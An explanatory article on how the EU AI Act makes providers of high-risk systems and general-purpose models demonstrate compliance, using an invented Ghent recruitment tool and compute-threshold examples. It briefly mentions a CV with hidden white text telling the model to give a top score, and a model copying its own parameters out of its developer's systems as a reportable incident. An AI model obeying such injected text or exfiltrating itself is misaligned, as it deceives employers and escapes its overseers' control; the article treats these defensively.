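# How the EU AI Act makes AI developers show that they comply, and whether an international regime could do the same

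## What does the AI Act require, and what does it mean to carry the burden of proof?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages, the last of the main ones in August 2028. A large part of the law concerns evidence. A company that wants to sell certain kinds of AI in Europe must document how it built and tested the product and why it thinks the product meets the rules, and it must give that documentation to any regulator who asks for it.

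The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and agreeing on a final text took more than three years. Smuha (2025), in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, traces the law to two worries. Existing legislation left gaps where AI could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and the EU feared that member states would each fill those gaps with their own rules, so that a product legal in Spain could be illegal in Poland. The second worry explains much of the law's form, since the EU already had a method for setting common safety rules for goods that cross its internal borders.

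### A product-safety law, applied to software

That method covers toys, medical devices, machines and many other products. The law sets requirements in general terms. The maker tests its product against them, compiles a technical file, declares in writing that the product conforms and puts the CE mark on it. For some riskier products, an outside organisation called a notified body has to check the maker's work first. The product can then be sold anywhere in the EU, and national inspectors check products already on sale. No public authority approves most goods in advance, but the maker is responsible if a product turns out not to conform.

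Smuha describes the AI Act as "product safety legislation at heart". The Act's *Recital 9* ties the rules for high-risk AI to the New Legislative Framework, the set of EU laws from 2008 and 2019 behind the CE-marking system. The Act also uses the framework's vocabulary. The amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a conformity assessment as "the process of demonstrating whether the requirements" for a high-risk system "have been fulfilled".

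In EU product law, harmonised standards turn general legal requirements into specific ones that a test laboratory can check. European standards bodies write them, and a maker who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law assumes the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Such standards are easier to write for toy paint, where a laboratory can measure lead, than for software that ranks job applicants, where someone must first decide how accurate and how fair the software has to be. The AI standards ran so late that in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the first of which had been due to start that August.

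### The groups of rules and who enforces them

The Act distinguishes trained AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3, from AI systems, which are products often built around a model. The main duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

The Act bans some AI practices outright. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

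High-risk systems are legal if their providers meet requirements on matters like risk management, data quality and human oversight, and document all this before sale. A system can be high-risk because of its use, from a list that includes hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. If a provider concludes that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, it must still write down that assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this registration requirement in 2025, but Parliament and the member states refused, according to the law firm Cooley.

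The Act's transparency rules are lighter. People must be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text as artificial.

Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, late in the process. Smuha notes that the first draft had no such rules and that legislators changed their minds as generative AI spread after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Providers must keep technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. For the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, they must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. An AI system that falls in none of these groups faces no new requirements of this kind.

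Who enforces the Act depends mostly on whether the rules concern AI systems or general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities check AI systems once they are on the market. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, which is not a separate legal entity. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports researchers' concern that national enforcement could be uneven. Every member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states.

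An amendment in July 2026 moved some of this work to the AI Office in Brussels, which now has exclusive charge of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore oversees a chatbot from the company that trained the model behind it, while a national authority oversees a start-up's recruitment tool that runs on another company's model. National authorities also still oversee AI in regulated products and systems provided by police, border authorities and banks. Fines for the most serious breaches of the Act can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3 percent of turnover.

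### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk rules. Older descriptions of the Act give outdated dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current ones. The date for older models in the table below comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*.

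| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses |
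| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The rules for the listed uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later, so the delays are sixteen and twelve months. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those deadlines. In its recitals, the European Union blames late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. According to Cooley, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks to measure it against. That is a real weakness in a law built on the maker's own proof, because a duty to show conformity is worth little until somebody has settled what counts as conformity.

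The amendment also exempts many existing systems. A high-risk system already on sale before the new dates comes under the rules only if its provider later changes the design significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before the deadline, the exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

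As of December 2026, the duty to demonstrate compliance applies to general-purpose models but not yet to most high-risk systems. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

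### Producing evidence and losing a close case

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean more than one thing, so whether any of this puts the burden on the developer depends on which meaning is intended. A restaurant example shows the difference.

Suppose the law tells restaurants to keep meat at 5°C or colder, to write down the refrigerator's temperature every morning and evening, and to show the log to any inspector who asks. The duty to keep the log and hand it over is a burden of production, which is an obligation to put evidence forward. It makes sense to place this burden on the restaurant, because its staff are near the refrigerator all day, while the inspector comes perhaps once a year. A rule of this kind is a duty to demonstrate, because the inspector can ask for the log without suspecting that the meat was warm, and an owner with no log can get a fine even if the meat was cold the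 whole time.

Now suppose the log is complete and every entry reads 4 or 5, but the inspector tests the thermometer and finds that it sometimes reads a degree or two low. The meat may have been fine, or it may have spent some nights at 6. The owner hands over all the evidence, including the thermometer and the repair bills, and the question is still open. When the evidence leaves a question undecided, whoever carries the burden of persuasion loses. The restaurant is therefore fined if it carries the burden, but if the inspector carries it, the same evidence leads to no finding of a breach and no fine.

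In the first version, the owner produces all the evidence but doesn't lose if it leaves the case undecided. A law could instead require no log but make a restaurant accused of serving warm meat prove that the meat was cold. That would reverse the burden of proof in the strict sense, because the restaurant, not its accuser, would carry the burden of persuasion.

The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden, is how sure the decision-maker has to be. Courts seldom put a number on it, but suppose the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that the meat was too warm. An inspector who carries the burden wins if the standard is "more likely than not" but loses if the law requires something like 75 percent.

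When the standard of proof is "more likely than not", moving the burden from one side to the other changes the outcome only if the evidence is evenly balanced. When the standard is 75 percent, it changes the outcome whenever the chance of a breach is between 25 and 75 percent, because neither side can meet the standard and the side with the burden loses. The burden therefore matters most when the standard is high and the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about AI will often be inconclusive, because a model that behaved well in every test may still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested.

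The amended Act has wording that fits both halves of the restaurant story. A high-risk provider's technical documentation must "demonstrate" that the system complies, as the restaurant's log does. When the AI Office supervises AI systems, it needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach before it opens a formal investigation, and a clause on access to its files mentions information "necessary to prove an infringement". This wording suggests that the Office has to prove a breach itself, though a few phrases don't settle who carries the burden of proof across the whole Act.

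The distinction matters internationally because a state that accuses a foreign developer of crossing an agreed limit rarely has the evidence, which the developer holds in another country. The Act is a working example of a law that makes the developer supply that evidence.

The Act is a domestic example, though, in the sense that it operates inside the EU's own legal order. Twenty-seven states take part, but they share one body of law, a Commission that can fine companies and a Court of Justice that reviews its decisions, and no government outside the EU has agreed to any of it. The Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and also providers abroad whose systems' output is used in the EU. A model developer in California or Hangzhou that stays out of Europe entirely has no obligations to the AI Office. The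 Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Research and testing before a model reaches the market are largely outside its scope too, although the European Commission says a company must notify it of any model in development that the company knows will rank among the most advanced. Military and security systems and pre-market research are the areas in which one government would have most reason to worry about what another's developers are doing.

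## How must the provider of a high-risk system show that it conforms?

Suppose a company in Ghent with 40 staff and €8 million in yearly sales builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool reads CVs, gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter a sorted list. It runs on a language model that the company licenses from a larger developer. The company and the numbers in this example are invented. The company plans to launch the tool in March 2028, three months after the rules for listed high-risk uses start, so the tool will not be exempt as an existing system.

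### Deciding whether the tool is high-risk

The company classifies its own product. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, so the tool counts as high-risk unless the company can use an exemption in Article 6(3). The exemption covers a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

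- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment on the list.

The ranking tool doesn't qualify for the exemption, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated evaluation of someone's personal aspects, such as their performance at work. Scoring CVs easily fits that definition.

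A second product from the same company, which only converts CVs into one layout, could probably use it. Before selling the converter, the company would still have to document its assessment and register the product, and any national authority could ask for the assessment. A tool that marks missing qualifications is a harder case. It does preparatory work if the recruiter still reads every CV, but it comes close to ranking if recruiters stop reading the marked ones. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples. In June they were still a draft, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

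Parliament and the member states decided to keep the registration duty for exempted systems but shortened the form. The European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the regulation's recitals, yet the regulation deletes the short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption and the list of member states where the system is on sale. The public will see which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

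### Building the file

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the tool itself. Under Article 9, the company must run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use. It must identify the foreseeable risks to applicants, both when recruiters use the tool as intended and when they misuse it in ways the company could expect, such as rejecting everyone who scores below 60 without opening their CVs. It must then reduce these risks through the tool's design as far as is technically feasible, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

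Article 10 concerns data. Suppose the company trains the tool on 200,000 past hiring decisions by its customers. It must make sure that this data is relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the tool will rank and, as far as possible, free of errors. It must also look for biases and correct them. The company has decided beforehand that, among equally qualified applicants, the shares of men and women on the shortlist may differ by at most 3 percentage points. In the first test, the tool shortlists 24 percent of the men and 17 percent of the women, because it marks down applicants with career breaks. The company retrains it, and the gap falls to 2 points. A similar check on ethnic origin needs sensitive personal data. The company may use such data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

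The remaining requirements mostly concern the tool in use. It must log events automatically and come with instructions that state its accuracy and what could reduce it. Recruiters must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. They also need help to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such output. The tool must also resist attacks, such as an applicant hiding a line of white text in a CV that instructs the model to give a top score.

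None of these articles sets a numerical threshold. They call for "an appropriate level of accuracy" and data that is "sufficiently representative", and they require somebody to judge the remaining risk acceptable without specifying who. At the design stage, the provider therefore chooses both the tests and the limits for passing them. The company chose the 3-point limit itself. A competitor could choose 6 points, and both products would pass their makers' tests. An authority may later reject either limit, and Article 8 requires both companies to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

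Before launch, Article 11 requires the company to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and the company must keep it up to date afterwards. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the tool's purpose, the design choices, the origin of the training data, the oversight measures, the metrics and why they suit the purpose, the standards applied and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale. It also requires test logs and all test reports, dated and signed. On that wording, a failed test belongs in the file along with the later successful one. An inspector has to be able to trace each requirement to the test or design choice that meets it, so a description of how the tool works would not be enough. Small companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

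The language model's developer holds some of the evidence. The Ghent company did not train the model, so it cannot know what went into the training data unless the developer tells it. Article 25 requires the two firms to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the developer will give. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a written quality management system with thirteen elements. These include procedures for testing, handling data, reporting serious incidents and dealing with authorities, and a framework that sets out which managers and staff are responsible for what. A firm of 40 people may scale the system to its size, provided that the level of protection does not drop.

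### Harmonised standards and the presumption they create

A harmonised standard could settle some of these choices for the company. The Commission requests the standards, and CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, write them in their joint technical committee, JTC 21. National members and other interested parties comment on each draft, and the members normally vote on the final version. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the standard's substance and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins with that citation.

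An authority can rebut the presumption by showing that the provider did not follow the standard. It can also point to a requirement that the standard leaves out, since the presumption does not cover it. If the provider followed the standard and the system still fails a requirement, the standard may be flawed. Under Article 79, an authority that takes a system off its national market must report whether shortcomings in a harmonised standard were among the reasons.

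Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow one must document how else it meets the requirements. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" when suitable standards fail to appear, and a provider that does not follow those must justify that its solution is at least equivalent.

One can therefore argue that standards shift some of the work of proof back to the authority. Without a standard, the Ghent company has to explain why a 3-point limit is strict enough. If a cited standard allowed 5 points and prescribed the test, the company would only need to show that it ran the test and passed. An authority that still thought the tool discriminated would have to explain why passing was not enough. The argument is sound for a standard that sets limits. It is much weaker for a standard that only tells companies to have a procedure for choosing a limit, because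 the company would still have to defend the limit it chose. Whether the presumption also decides who loses an evenly balanced case is a separate question.

The standards are badly late. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the Commission's first request set a deadline of April 2025, and a second request moved it to August 2026. The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The other standards were well behind it when Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) took stock on 10 July:

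| Subject | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Public consultation until 16 July 2026 |
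| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation over, comments under review in July |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Consultation due in September 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Consultation due in September 2026 |

After consultation, each draft still needs revision, approval, publication and the Commission's review, so EN 18286 is the only one likely to carry a presumption of conformity at the end of 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards from the joint committee and 35 in development, but the published ones include documents on the environmental sustainability of AI and the competence of AI ethicists, which give no such presumption.

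The standards are arriving in an unhelpful order for the ranking tool. EN 18286 describes how a company should organise its work, and it won't settle whether a ranking is fair. The drafts on bias and data might, but they were the furthest behind in July. The wording of Article 40 also leaves a gap, because its presumption refers to the requirements for the system in Articles 8 to 15, while quality management is in Article 17. The 2026 amendment added a paragraph to Article 40 that mentions a presumption for both groups of articles, so legislators seem to have assumed that it covers both, but they didn't change the original sentence.

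### Self-assessment, signature and records

With the file ready, the Ghent company assesses its own conformity. Under the internal-control procedure in Annex VI, it verifies that its quality system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that the way it designed and monitors the tool matches the file. Nobody outside the company has to look at anything at this stage. Other systems need an outside check, depending on what they do:

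| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Listed use other than biometrics (hiring, exams, credit scoring and others) | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the provider applied them only in part | A notified body |
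| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, where an outside check is needed | The market surveillance authority, in the role of notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Biometrics here means identifying people remotely, sorting them by their bodily features, or inferring their emotions. A notified body examines the quality system and the technical file, and its certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Most of those standards are unfinished, so few manufacturers could skip the notified body today.

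The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity. Under Article 47, by doing so it assumes "responsibility for compliance" with the requirements. If a later test uncovers a bias, the company cannot defend itself by saying that no authority objected at launch. It also puts a digital CE mark on the tool and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. A provider from outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the key documents for the authorities and must end the relationship if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules.

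The company must keep the technical documentation, the quality-system documents and the declaration for ten years after the tool goes on the market. The automatic logs must be kept for at least six months. Someone who complains a year after a rejection may find that the tool's documentation still exists but the logs from that day do not, unless the provider or the employer chose to keep them longer. The company must also repeat the assessment if it makes a change to the tool that it did not plan for at the start and that affects compliance.

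### Objections to self-assessment and private standards

Self-assessment depends heavily on checks after sale, which find some defects more easily than others. When a dangerous toy injures a child, the parents complain and inspectors take the toy off the shelves. Inspectors get far fewer warnings about discrimination, because a rejected applicant sees neither the ranking nor the technical file and can't compare scores with 500 other applicants. The company also earns money if it decides that a 3-point gap is acceptable, even though that decision affects other people's right to equal treatment.

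A defender of the Act can reply that outside assessors would not solve this. Until people agree how large a gap is too large, a notified body would have to make up a limit too, and there may not be enough qualified bodies to examine every recruitment tool in Europe. Article 43 also lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Applicants keep their rights under discrimination law whatever mark the tool carries. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can obtain the provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't settle the question, these bodies can request a technical test of the tool. This makes up for some of what applicants cannot see, although somebody has to suspect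 the tool first.

The objection to the standards is that they let private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set limits that democracies normally leave to legislators and courts. Few people mind if engineers on their committees settle how to measure a refrigerator's temperature, but a cited standard could also decide, with legal effect, how unequally a recruitment tool may treat women. Article 41 of the Act responds to this problem by allowing the Commission to write common specifications itself on several grounds, one of which is that harmonised standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". However, the Commission can use this power only while the Official Journal cites no standard covering the same requirement and none is likely to appear there within a reasonable period, so it cannot use it to correct a weak standard that it has already cited.

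The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, so the standards organisations do not have the last word. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. JTC 21 has a task group for bringing in under-represented groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports on the drafting for outsiders. These efforts to widen participation do less to answer the complaint that a committee is the wrong place for the decision.

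Delays to the standards have also made participation less useful. In October 2025 the standards organisations adopted an emergency measure for AI standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. If the public consultation on a draft succeeds, the members can skip the final vote, and the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. EN 18286 did go through a formal vote, according to Danish Standards. But if the draft on bias skips that vote, a trade union that objects to the limit it sets may have to wait for the second edition to get an answer, while providers already rely on the first.

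### Answering a reasoned request

In the autumn of 2028 the Belgian market surveillance authority writes to the Ghent company. Article 16(k) obliges a provider to demonstrate the conformity of its system "upon a reasoned request" (reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Obligations of Providers of High-Risk AI Systems*). Article 21, as worded in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, requires the provider to hand over all the information and documentation necessary to demonstrate conformity, in an official EU language that the authority can easily understand, as well as the automatic logs if the provider controls them.

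The Act does not define "reasoned". The authority evidently has to give reasons, but neither article requires it to suspect a breach first. Other articles in the amended text do set such a threshold. A national authority needs "sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk before it opens an evaluation under Article 79, and the AI Office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it starts a formal investigation. Because legislators included such conditions there but not in Article 21, the more natural reading of Article 21 is that the authority must explain what it is checking and why it needs the material.

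Article 78 supports this reading, since it lets authorities request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers. When the AI Office requests information from the providers it supervises, it must state the legal basis and the purpose, specify what it needs and set a deadline. The Act does not impose this list on national authorities, but it is a fair guide to what their letters should contain. A letter explaining that the authority is checking every recruitment tool on sale in Belgium for bias, and needs the test reports by sex and age, would probably be enough, but an unexplained demand for every document the company has would not. No court has ruled on the phrase in this Act, because the duty does not apply yet.

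Like the restaurant owner with no temperature log, the company breaches a duty if it has no evidence that its system conforms. That holds even if the system's rankings are fair and the authority has found nothing wrong.

### Inspection, source code and wrong exemptions

An authority that is not satisfied with the company's answer can examine the evidence itself. Article 74 gives it full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as its tasks require. It may get remote access through a programming interface. With the 200,000 hiring decisions, the Belgian authority could rerun the company's test, or test for something the company left out, such as age.

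The authority can see the system's source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to assess conformity, and has either exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. Everyone involved must protect trade secrets. If the missing information concerns the licensed language model, the authority can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with whatever it considers relevant.

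Suppose the authority now has sufficient reason to think the tool puts applicants' fundamental rights at risk. Under Article 79, it evaluates the tool against all the Act's requirements. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. If the company does not act adequately, the authority bans or restricts the tool in Belgium and notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other national authorities must restrict the tool too. Even if the evaluation finds that the tool complies with the Act, Article 82 allows the authority to order measures if the tool still presents a risk.

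Article 80 covers providers that wrongly claimed the exemption. Suppose the Ghent company had claimed it by describing its ranking tool as preparatory work. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt this would evaluate the classification and, if it found the tool high-risk, order the company to meet all the requirements by a deadline. The company would face a fine if it missed the deadline, or if it had misclassified the tool to avoid the rules. A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time is not fined under this article. This makes the exemption tempting in doubtful cases, and the shorter registration form gives authorities less information for choosing which claims to examine.

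### Fines, and which rules already apply

Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for a provider that breaches its duties under Article 16, including the duty to demonstrate conformity. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request is €7.5 million or 1 percent. For large companies the limit is whichever of the two figures is higher, and for small ones whichever is lower. The Ghent company, with €8 million in turnover, risks at most €240,000 for the breach and €80,000 for the misleading answer. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €60 million and €20 million.

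A provider that withholds the relevant part of a damning file has not only supplied incomplete information but also arguably failed to demonstrate conformity, which falls under the higher ceiling. The gap between the two ceilings therefore gives providers less reason to withhold information than it seems to. When setting a fine, authorities must consider whether the provider cooperated, acted on purpose and reported the breach itself. National law settles the remaining details, and in some member states courts will impose the fines.

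As of December 2026, most of these rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The amendment postponed Articles 6 to 27, which contain the classification rules, the requirements, the provider's duties and the reasoned request. It did not postpone Articles 40 to 49, so the rules on standards, conformity assessment, CE marking and registration have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Those rules have almost no practical effect until the classification rules apply, although a provider can already build its quality system around EN 18286. Authorities can already use Article 79 and the fines in Article 99, but only against breaches of rules that already apply, such as the bans and most of the transparency duties. They will have no use for Article 80 until providers can claim the exemption it is meant to check.

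## What must the developer of a general-purpose model show?

The Ghent company's ranking tool runs on a language model that a larger developer trained. That developer has had its own duties since August 2025, while the rules for the tool start in December 2027. The developer must keep evidence about the model and produce it for the Commission, and how much evidence depends on whether the model counts as one with systemic risk. It does not need a conformity assessment, CE mark or notified body before it sells the model.

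### What every provider must document

The Act sets no numerical threshold for when a model counts as general-purpose, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model trained only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times as many operations, because it performs one narrow task.

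Article 53, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives every provider of such a model four tasks:

- write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request;
- inform companies that want to build the model into their own products;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightholders who have opted out of having their works mined for data;
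- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, which include the model's tasks and architecture, the number of its parameters (the values that training adjusts), the origin of the training data, and the computation and energy that training used. The information that the developer gives other companies must let the Ghent company understand what the model can and cannot do and meet its own duties, although the developer may protect its trade secrets.

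A high-risk provider's documentation, like the file in Ghent, must show that the system meets the Act's safety requirements. For a general-purpose model, Article 53 requires a description of the model and its evaluation results, but it sets no level of safety that an ordinary model must reach. A provider whose model often gives dangerous medical advice meets its documentation duty if the documentation records this accurately, though other laws may still make the provider liable for the harm.

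Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two tasks if the licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, and if they publish the parameters and information on the architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, because people can't tell from a published model what went into it. The Commission interprets the licence condition strictly, so a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

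### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their possible harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

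Here a provider must show that it looked for dangers competently and did enough about the ones it found, as well as give an accurate description. The Commission expects this work to continue for as long as the model exists, with more thorough checks before key decisions such as a release. It also interprets the duty to report broadly, so that it covers serious security breaches, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems.

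### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models ("high-impact capabilities"), or if the Commission designates it as equivalent to such a model. Training computation is easier to measure than capabilities, so the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

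The Commission accepts two ways of estimating this figure. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the running time in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the average share of that speed in use (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose the developer behind the Ghent tool trained its model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and average utilisation was 40 percent, so the chips together averaged 8 × 10^18 operations a second. The run therefore used about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly six times the threshold of 10^25. At that average rate, it passed the threshold halfway through its fifteenth day.

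The other method suits standard dense transformer language models. It multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × 10^25 operations. A developer can check one estimate against the other.

A provider's estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, in its best judgement. An error of that size makes no difference at 6.2 × 10^25. With 3,000 chips, though, the same run comes to 9.3 × 10^24, just below the threshold, and the true figure could be 1.2 × 10^25. A provider this close to the threshold has to keep counting because later training adds to the total, and fine-tuning that used another tenth of the original computation would push the model over.

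If a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts toward the 10^25 threshold, unless the data is publicly accessible. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count. Nor does the computation used to train a larger "parent" model when the new model learns from its outputs, a technique called distillation. A small model distilled from a very capable one can therefore stay under the threshold and still be dangerous, which is one reason the Commission needs its separate power of designation.

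Companies that modify someone else's model rarely become providers of it. Under the Commission's test, they do so if the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For the developer's model, that threshold would be about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, far more than a firm of 40 people in Ghent could afford.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

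A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will cross it. Developers reserve their chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. The developer in the example would therefore have to send its notice around the start of training, report 6.2 × 10^25, and explain how it calculated that total. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model anyway.

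According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can contest the classification by presenting, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, it must reject them, and the classification stands.

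Suppose, to simplify, that the Commission judges capability by a single benchmark on which the best models score 80. A provider with good evidence that its new model will score between 45 and 60 has a strong case, because a model that far behind the leaders can't have high-impact capabilities. Another provider forecasts a score between 65 and 85. Its model may or may not match the best, and nobody will know before training ends. Because the evidence leaves the question undecided, this provider fails to demonstrate the absence of risk and doesn't get the exemption. The provider therefore carries something very close to a burden of persuasion on whether the extra duties apply. The Commission has not found a breach, however, and it imposes no fine.

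The Commission describes a slightly different test in its guidelines. The provider has the burden of "adducing evidence" against the presumption, which sounds like a burden of production, and the Commission will ask whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Raising serious doubt may be easier than proving that no risk exists, but the word "manifestly" makes the provider with the 65-to-85 forecast unlikely to succeed. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

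The exception is narrow, partly because a provider cannot use added safeguards to argue that its model is harmless. If the provider trained the model to refuse questions about building weapons, the Commission would credit this as risk reduction under Article 55 but still classify the model as one with systemic risk. The extra duties also apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while the provider contests the classification, and they end only if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments.

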